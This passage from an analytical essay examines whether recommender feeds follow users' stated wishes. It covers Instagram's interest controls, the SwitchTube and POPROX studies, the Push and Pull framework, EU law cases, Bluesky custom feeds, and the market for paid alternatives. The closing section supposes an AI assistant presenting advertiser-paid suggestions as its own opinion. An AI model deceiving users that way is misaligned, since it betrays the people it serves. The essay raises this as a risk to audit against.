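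Part of the reason may be technical. CLEAR stores each interest as a phrase and searches for videos on that subject, and "people I follow" isn't a subject. But Instagram already has a record of whom each person follows, so it could add a separate control. A shortage of friends' posts is a more plausible obstacle, although it wouldn't explain why people can't ask for more from the musicians and newspapers they follow.

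### Whether the controls change the feed

Such controls may not do much. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation described YouTube's user controls as "ineffective" in the title of a report. Carroll and colleagues cite Mozilla's research as evidence that buttons such as "see less often" frequently don't work, and note that people rarely use them.

A button under one video also gives the system very little information. If Ruth presses "not interested" on a clip about a flooded railway, she might be tired of floods, trains, bad news or that presenter's voice. She could explain which in a sentence, but that helps only if the system acts on it.

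Guo and colleagues tested whether Instagram responds when people add interests to the list. On the day people declared new interests, Instagram showed them a matching video for an average of 79.6% of those interests, counting only people who went on to watch more than ten videos that day. A separate AI model judged that 87.2% of the videos Instagram had matched to declared interests were on topic.

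Some of those videos would have turned up anyway. To find out how many, Meta took random groups of users and switched off one more part of the system for each successive group. The table shows how much switching off each part reduced the share of new interests that got a matching video the same day.

| Part removed | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Extra ranking points for videos that match a new interest | 8.7 |
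| Places reserved near the top of the feed | 11.1 |
| Searches for videos that match the interest | 13.7 |
| All three | 33.5 |

Without these parts, the share would have been around 46%, although Meta defined the measure slightly differently in the two studies. The 33.5-point difference therefore measures what the control adds better than the 79.6% figure does. The size of each loss may also depend on the order in which Meta removed the parts.

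These results support Carroll and colleagues' recommendation to include requests at the retrieval stage, because adding points during ranking has no effect on a video that the system never retrieved.

A feed can also respond too strongly, since boosting every match could fill it with one topic. CLEAR counts how many matching items each person has recently seen and promotes the topic less as the count rises. When Meta updated these counts immediately instead of daily and adjusted how strongly they limit a topic, its measure of days with too much of one topic fell by 15.4%.

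The evidence on removing topics is weaker. Removed topics reappeared 11.8% less often with a new method that also demotes similar material than with Meta's existing filter. This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often people still see something they asked to avoid.

Meta ran all these tests on its own system. Outsiders can't switch off parts of Instagram, but they could ask a random half of a group of volunteers to add the same topic and then count the matching videos in everyone's feeds. This would also show whether the effect lasts beyond the first day.

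### How much a request should count

Even if a control works perfectly, someone still has to choose how large *w* should be. Instagram users with at least one declared interest liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip them within three seconds. If Instagram set *w* to maximise likes, it would show people more of what they had asked for, and if it set *w* to maximise viewing time, it would probably show them less.

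People may ask for things they approve of but don't much enjoy, like Ruth's history films on a tired evening. Or Instagram may be worse at choosing videos about a newly declared interest because it has little behaviour to learn from. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't separate these explanations. The matching videos got likes at nearly twice the rate of videos people found through Instagram's search, and 26% more viewing time.

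*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes building POPROX, a small news service that faced the same question without Meta's resources. It emails subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press articles every day. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and can change their ratings at any time. The team considered this essential because some readers want sport every day and others never want it.

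The team's recommendation model learned from the headlines people clicked and had no obvious place for a declared interest, so they fed it a written definition of each topic as though it were a headline. They subtracted a score for the topics a reader didn't want from a score for the topics the reader wanted, then merged the resulting list with one based on clicks. This worked acceptably for readers with narrow interests, but the team couldn't see how to extend it to people, places and other finer subjects.

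Higley and colleagues looked for research on how to combine the two lists and found very little. Commercial news apps commonly ask readers for their interests, but the team found no news recommendation papers that used the answers as a signal. The usual accuracy tests don't help much either, because they mostly measure how well a system predicts behaviour. If Ruth says she wants no sport and then clicks on a football headline, a system that showed her football despite her request would score better than one that left it out. The team relied largely on reading the recommendations themselves, which they found unsatisfactory.

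They also worried that more control could leave readers less informed. A subscriber who turns politics down to the minimum has made a clear choice, but an editor might still think they should hear about an election.

### Switching instead of blending

Designers can avoid choosing a weight by letting people decide when a feed makes recommendations. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) first asked 606 American YouTube users what they would change about their viewing. Of the goals people mentioned, 37% were about spending less time on YouTube, and 51% were about watching more of one kind of video or less of another, which a screen-time limit does not help with.

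The researchers then built an Android app for watching YouTube videos, with two modes. Focus opened with a search box, hid recommendations by default and stopped after each video. Explore opened with an endless list of popular videos and automatically played the next one. Forty-six people used the app for three weeks, spending a week with each mode and a final week able to switch between them. The ratings in the table are out of seven, and all the figures are medians.

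| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes spent in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started in the week | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |

People rated Focus above Explore on all three scales, even though they spent more time in it. They started fewer videos but watched each one for longer. The version with the switch also beat Explore on every scale, but it significantly beat Focus only on satisfaction.

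But Explore was a poor substitute for YouTube. It showed everyone the same popular videos because the researchers couldn't get access to personalised recommendations, and it added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting. Real recommendations would probably have been more satisfying and more tempting. The version with the switch always came last, so people may have rated it higher partly because they were used to the app by then. All the participants also already wanted to change how they used YouTube.

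How people used the switch is more informative than the ratings. They changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the week, so most didn't pick one and stay there. Some chose a mode to suit the occasion, such as Focus for fixing a flat tyre and Explore for entertainment. Others searched in Focus, watched what they had come for, and then turned on Explore so that recommendations could help them discover related videos on the same subject.

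This arrangement would suit both of Ruth's needs. She could look up her father's steam engine without seeing a row of crime dramas beside the results, then switch modes when she wanted something to watch. She would also know which mode had produced the results on her screen, whereas in a blended feed she couldn't tell how much her request had affected them. But she would have to remember to switch, and the people who used Compass without prompts show how easy it is to forget a control.

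Lukoff and colleagues suggest that an app could always open in Focus and use the first search to decide whether to turn on recommendations. A search for "flat tire" would keep the app in Focus, while one for "standup comedy" would turn recommendations on. Ruth wouldn't have to switch modes herself, but the app would again be inferring what she wanted from a couple of words.

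## Is there a market for products that give people control over their attention?

Suppose a new company offers Ruth a feed for £8 a month that shows her only what she has chosen to see. To survive, the company needs enough paying customers, and it has to make good suggestions with no record of what she or anyone else has watched. It also needs an advantage that the large platforms won't copy as soon as it becomes popular.

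### What such a product would sell

*Push and Pull* defines control in a way that separates it from spending less time. In its framework, a platform weighs two interests. One is the value, U, that a person gets from what appears on the screen. The other is the value, V, to an *advocate*, meaning anyone who wants to influence what that person sees, such as an advertiser or an influencer. The platform chooses the arrangement with the highest expected value of

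λU + (1 − λ)V

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the user. *Pull* is the U that the platform delivers as a share of the most it could deliver, and *push* is the same share for V.

Suppose Ruth's service has two equally visible places on her screen, three programmes to choose from, and a λ of 0.5.

| Programme | Value to Ruth | Value to advocates | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
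| Boat series | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Crime drama | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Quiz show that the service is promoting | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The service shows the quiz show and the boat series, which together are worth 13 to Ruth. The best pair for her would be worth 18, so her pull is 72%. Push is 10 out of a possible 11, or 91%. If λ rises above 7/12, the crime drama replaces the quiz show and her pull rises to 100%.

A blocking tool that closes the app after an hour would reduce Ruth's viewing, but the quiz show would still be there when she came back. In the SwitchTube experiment, people actually spent more time in the mode that made them feel more in control. People who think they watch too much may therefore want a different product from people who feel they didn't choose what they watched.

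A pull of 100% doesn't guarantee a good service, because pull compares a platform only with the best it could do with the information it has. A new platform that hasn't discovered Ruth's interest in boats might show her the crime drama and a popular comedy worth 4 to her. Its pull is 100% because it gives advocates no weight, but its suggestions are worth 12 to her in total, so she would be slightly better off with the old service and its quiz show.

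*Push and Pull* acknowledges that the framework also infers value from behaviour, with all the problems that brings. Attention clarity requires more than pull, since Ruth would also need to know why a programme is on her screen and be able to change the rule that put it there. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a feed on the social network Bluesky that comes close to this, with a settings panel that shows every step of the ranking as it runs.

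### What people say and what they do

*Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, published by the campaign coalition People vs Big Tech, suggests wide demand. It reports that support for basing feeds on what users decide to see, instead of on profiling, reached 77% in Ireland. But the question didn't ask people to give anything up, so it was easy to agree.

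European law should provide a better test. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The European Commission says this gives people more choice over what they see, but it apparently doesn't know how many people use the option. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that in August 2025 the Commission was looking for contractors to find out how often people switch to such a feed, and he still treated it as an open question in July 2026.

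Low take-up of unprofiled feeds would be hard to interpret, because platforms have made them unattractive. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections, and the unprofiled version lacked some of the usual functions. The court said that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue". On YouTube, according to a complaint by the campaign group EDRi, people who switch off recommendations based on profiling get a blank screen and lose their watch history.

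Official audits may not reveal how much such designs discourage people. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that the audits required under the Act overlook how users experience these controls.

The Dutch case has created a fairer test of demand. Meta changed its apps in the Netherlands in January 2026, although about 4% of users didn't see the changes until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. According to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), by August Meta appeared to be complying with all the court's orders, though it had taken the case to the Dutch supreme court. Dutch users can now easily find the option of an unprofiled feed, and their choice stays in place. Meta could estimate demand by comparing how many people use that feed in the Netherlands and in Belgium, where it didn't have to make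 the change.

Tools for limiting use are also poorly designed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) cites internal Meta and TikTok data made public through American lawsuits. Among users under 18, adoption of screen-time tools, break reminders or parental controls was often below 2%. But 78% of adults in the digital addiction experiment kept limits that restricted their use. Those adults were volunteers whom researchers guided through the settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the wide gap suggests that take-up depends heavily on how a company presents a tool.

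Companies such as Freedom and Opal sell standalone software that blocks distracting apps and websites, and Brick sells a small device that people tap with their phone to lock or unlock apps. All three are private companies, and most figures about their sales come from their own publicity.

The digital addiction research estimated that overuse costs the average person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year. If that is roughly right, a tool that removed all unwanted use would be worth less than $7 a month to the average person. Real tools remove only part of it, and phones already include free tools. People who lose more than 100 minutes a day to self-control problems would gain far more than the average, so a small market of heavy users is much more plausible than a mass market.

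### Feeds that people choose on Bluesky

Bluesky makes it unusually easy to choose how a feed works. Anyone can set up a custom feed on their own computer. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers, explains that when somebody opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends that person's identifier to the feed creator's computer and gets back a ranked list of posts. Bluesky doesn't restrict how the creator makes the list. Other people can search for the feed and pin it to the top of their screen.

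Plenty of people have made feeds, but few feeds have attracted an audience. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) counted 88,302 of them.

| Custom feeds on Bluesky | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All feeds | 88,302 | |
| Feeds with no posts | 21,517 | 24.4% of all feeds |
| Feeds with at least one subscriber | 49,069 | 55.6% of all feeds |
| Feeds with 1–10 subscribers | 37,801 | 77.0% of feeds with subscribers |
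| Feeds with more than 100 subscribers | about 1,360 | 2.8% of feeds with subscribers |

The study reports 1,319,921 unique subscribers, but this figure probably counts subscriptions, so a person with five feeds would count five times. It is about what you get by multiplying the 49,069 feeds that have subscribers by their average of 26.9 subscribers. Bluesky had over 42 million accounts in January 2026 (Perez, 2026, *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap*), so at most about 3% of accounts had subscribed to a custom feed.

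Many of those accounts are inactive, so 3% probably understates interest. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) cites an estimate that 10.7 million people a month used the Bluesky app in spring 2026. If every subscription belonged to a different person who was still active, subscribers would be about 12% of those users. The true share is probably between the two, which isn't bad for an optional feature, but these feeds are generally free.

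By the same estimate, Bluesky had 22.1 million monthly app users at the end of 2024, so it had since lost about half of them. A wide choice of feeds was not enough to keep these users, though they may have left for reasons unrelated to feeds, such as the absence of friends or a lack of disagreement, which Lagidze emphasises.

Willison (2026) describes a popular custom feed, a For You feed used by around 72,000 people, that infers what people want by applying collaborative filtering to likes. Some people who chose their own algorithm therefore chose one that decides what to show them based on behaviour. They chose it knowingly, though, and can switch to another with a tap.

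Barua and colleagues point out that building a feed from scratch takes effort and gives up the benefits of learning from large amounts of behaviour. On this evidence, a company that wants Ruth's £8 would do better to offer her a few good feeds than tools for building her own.

### Staying because other people stay

A person may dislike a social network and still be unwilling to leave while everyone else is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it.

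The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate their accounts. They told the students, truthfully, that the study would go ahead if the researchers could recruit two thirds of the university. This gave students a reason to answer carefully, since their answers might have real consequences.

| Question, for four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
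|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user needs to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average payment a user needs to quit if the other participants are also quitting | $40 | $36 |
| Average amount a user would pay for all participants, including themselves, to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Users who would be better off if the app did not exist | 64% | 48% |

The first row suggests that people value the product highly, and the third suggests that it harms them. Both can be true, because quitting alone means missing out on what everyone else is doing. Students without a TikTok account would have paid even more, an average of $67, for the others to quit. When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, people still valued the apps positively under every measure, so the students didn't just dislike technology in general.

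These amounts come from the 2023 working paper. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. The results describe students when TikTok and Instagram were central to campus life, and older people with fewer friends on an app may not feel trapped by it.

This trap is a serious problem for a rival social network. A student who switches to it alone loses something worth $59 every four weeks, so the rival would have to provide at least that much value before charging anything. Many students would pay for everyone to leave, but the rival can't sell that. A school or a parents' group might come closer to achieving it by persuading a whole class to quit together.

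A rival avoids the trap if people can use it alongside the old network. In a survey by Mastodon (2026), a social network with a time-ordered feed, 61% of respondents said they still commonly used YouTube and 34% Instagram. Search and streaming have less of this problem, because Ruth loses very little if her friends search with Google and she doesn't.

### What subscriptions bring in

Kagi is a paid search engine that gives its members some control over what they see. It shows no advertisements, and members can block websites or move them up and down in their results. It charges $5 a month for 300 searches, $10 for unlimited searches, and $25 for a plan with more AI features. Kagi's public member count passed 50,000 in 2025.

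If Kagi's 50,000 members each paid $10 a month, the company would take in $6 million a year. The total would be $3 million if everyone had the cheapest plan and $15 million if everyone had the most expensive.

Kagi also has to pay for searches. If each search costs one cent and a member makes 300 a month, searches take $3 of the $10 monthly fee. That leaves $4.2 million a year from 50,000 members, enough to pay a few dozen people. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. The full $6 million in annual fees from 50,000 Kagi members would cover about two hours of that spending.

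Neeva tried to sell search to a much larger public and failed. Two former Google executives, Sridhar Ramaswamy and Vivek Raghunathan, founded the company in 2019 and raised about $77 million from investors. Its premium plan cost about $5 a month, so it would have needed roughly 1.3 million subscribers for a year to bring in as much as it had raised. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023. The founders said that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine.

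Kagi and Neeva offered similar products at similar prices, but Kagi started with its founder's own money and could survive on a small group of enthusiasts. Kagi's 50,000 users are good evidence that a market exists, though they are a tiny share of the people who use search engines. Neeva was well funded and didn't reach a mass market in four years, but its closure doesn't prove that reaching one is impossible.

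People are much more willing to pay to have less pushed at them by a service they already use. YouTube said in March 2025 that its Premium and Music services had 125 million subscribers, including people on free trials. Premium removes most advertisements from YouTube but leaves the recommendations in place. It also includes music and downloads, so the figure overstates the demand for removing advertisements. Still, subscribers didn't have to find a new service or give up any videos, as they would if they switched to a rival.

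*Push and Pull* proposes that platforms offer a paid "push-free" version. The number of buyers would be a better measure than any poll of how much people mind being pushed.

### Good results without years of clicks

An experiment in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) supports what Neeva's founders said about getting people to try something new. The researchers randomly assigned 2,354 desktop search users, 96% of whom mainly used Google, to several groups.

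When researchers made Google users choose a default search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group of Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. When those people could then choose freely, 33% of them stayed with Bing. So about 19% of everyone who got the offer ended up choosing Bing, 16 times the share among people who were only asked to choose. Two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

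A third group got $10 to switch to Bing for only two days, with no instructions afterwards. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using it two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who kept using it said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. Defaults can therefore leave people with a product they don't like as well as introduce them to one they do.

If 100 Google users get the offer, 58 take the $10 and 19 keep using Bing, so each user gained costs about $30. A subscription of $10 a month would cover this in about three months. But Bing is free, and many of those 19 would presumably leave if it started to charge.

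Many Google users had no strong preference between Google and Bing. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share among them to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, so roughly a quarter wouldn't switch for any amount the researchers offered. People who saw Bing's results in reverse order rated them as worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. This drop was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be as large as nine points.

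Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much Bing would gain from Google's records of searches and clicks. They measured relevance by how often people click the top result, and used searches that were new to Bing to estimate how this rate improves as data accumulates. They estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Each doubling of the data adds roughly the same small amount, so an engine that already has a lot of data needs an enormous amount more to improve noticeably.

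Bing already has many searches to learn from, so this result is less encouraging for a start-up with none. By the same estimates, the rate is about 18% for a completely new query, so a newcomer would start more than five percentage points below Bing. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions. Some of them had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

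A search engine can also use the words the user types, whereas a new feed has neither a query nor personal data to work with when somebody signs up. Alibaba's homepage lost more than 80% of its clicks when it ran without personal data.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks language models could reduce this disadvantage. In *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks*, he compares large platforms to a Mechanical Turk, a machine that seems clever but has people inside. Amazon can suggest bubble wrap to someone who buys packing tape, but its sales records don't show why people buy both. A language model might infer that the shopper is moving house and suggest home insurance and broadband, which those records might never link to tape.

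The model learned such connections from centuries of writing, and any company can pay to use the model. A newcomer can "rent the cold start", as Evans puts it, meaning it can make sensible suggestions before it has its own users to learn from.

The Bluesky interview study offers some support, since people liked 56% of the posts in feeds that a language model built without any record of their behaviour. But the researchers didn't compare those feeds with what a large platform would have shown the same people.

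Renting a model solves only half of the problem, as Evans admits. The service still has to learn what Ruth herself likes, and general knowledge could not reveal her weakness for boats. Evans mentions that the dating app Tinder has proposed looking through people's photographs to learn what they are like. This would be quick, but a company that promises users control might prefer to ask them. Ruth could also bring her own viewing history, since European law already gives people a right to copies of much of their data.

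Likes on Bluesky are public, so newcomers don't need to pay for data on other people's behaviour. Willison reports that the For You feed runs on a gaming computer in its creator's living room. If a hobbyist can serve 72,000 people from there, computing power isn't the main obstacle, at least for a feed of short posts. On other platforms, a start-up would lack access to the behavioural data, and often to the posts and videos too.

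### What incumbents will copy

A start-up might be the first to build a feed that does what people ask, because the large platforms earn their money from feeds that hold attention. It could begin with blogs and other long articles, which have no dominant personalised feed. If its feed became popular, the platforms would have to copy it.

There are several objections to this. The people who care most about choosing what they read often already have good subscriptions, so better ranking adds little for them. Others don't know what to ask for until they see it. A start-up also can't freely rearrange YouTube's videos, which is why Compass had to influence the feed from outside. And if all the product does is follow users' requests, a company with more users can add that as a feature.

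Events since then have mostly supported this last objection. Bluesky, a small company, did offer custom feeds first. *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules* (de Seta and Friedman, 2025) describes how Threads then added a custom feed tool that was easier to use but much less transparent. Meta added its other controls on Instagram and Threads before any start-up had become a serious threat, so it didn't need that pressure to act.

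But Meta still doesn't accept lasting requests on Threads, or requests on Instagram to see more from followed accounts. If Ruth asks for posts about boats, she stays in the same app and sees roughly as many advertisements as before. A lasting switch to a plain feed of followed accounts would probably cost Meta money.

If a tenth of Meta's users switched to a time-ordered feed and saw 38% fewer posts, as Twitter's users did, the total number of posts seen would fall by 3.8%. If revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $2.5 billion of the $64.6 billion it took in during one quarter. This estimate is rough, since Meta's apps differ from Twitter and Meta could show more advertisements per post, but the possible loss helps to explain why Meta has fought the Dutch ruling up to the supreme court.

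A rival therefore has the most room to compete where giving people control would cost the large platforms money, such as lasting choices, visible ranking rules and no payment from advocates. Most of Meta's controls change which topics appear but do not change λ.

Courts could change how much room there is for such products. If other countries follow the Dutch ruling, people will get part of what a rival would sell without paying for it, in apps their friends already use. But giving users control may become a legal advantage for smaller networks. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, reports that a German court named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples of networks that could keep hosts' legal protection from liability for what users post. The court misdescribed Bluesky's feeds, but Hof thinks its reasoning about user control could still help such networks.

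### Whether an assistant would serve an intent or sell it

An AI assistant might suit Ruth because she can tell it what she is looking for and it searches everywhere for her. *Push and Pull* notes that a model that served only the user could extract the useful part of a page and leave out the advertisements. This would increase pull, but it would also cut off the income of whoever made the page. Someone would still have to pay, and advocates might offer to.

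In 2012, Doc Searls used the phrase *intention economy* for a market he hoped to see, in which customers announce what they want and sellers compete to provide it. Recent critics use it for nearly the opposite. Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* describes a future in which companies record how a person's questions develop over time and sell the chance to influence the next one. Advertisers can already pay to appear when a shopper searches for shoes. In this future, they could pay to make her curious about expensive sustainable shoes before she realises she needs a new pair.

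According to the essay, this picture is "probably too dystopian" and might be decades away or never arrive. A milder version is already here, since Google sells advertisements in AI Mode. A labelled advertisement is a familiar kind of push, but Ruth would find it much harder to recognise a suggestion that an advertiser has paid for if it looks like the assistant's own opinion.

*Push and Pull* explains that when a platform understands a person more accurately, as better models allow, it can serve that person better and also help advocates target them better. If Ruth tells an assistant that her father is turning seventy, has a bad knee and loves steam engines, the assistant can use those details to find him a good present, but a seller could use them to persuade her to buy a bad one.

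A subscription reduces a company's temptation to sell influence over what its assistant recommends, but doesn't remove it. Suppose Ruth pays £10 a month for an assistant, and the company could also earn a 5% commission on what she buys. A £60 present would earn it £3, so four such purchases a month would bring in more than her subscription, and the company might take both. The company therefore has the most reason to sell influence over requests that lead to a purchase, since nobody is likely to pay much to change which documentary she watches.

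Ruth couldn't easily detect a change in λ by using the assistant, because she sees only one answer and doesn't know what a more loyal assistant would have suggested. An outside auditor could compare answers to the same requests with and without paying advertisers, if the company allowed it. *Push and Pull* recommends that platforms publish their pull and push figures, which would let customers compare services before they subscribe. Such a rule would help a rival that sells control, because customers would otherwise have to take its word that nobody else is paying.
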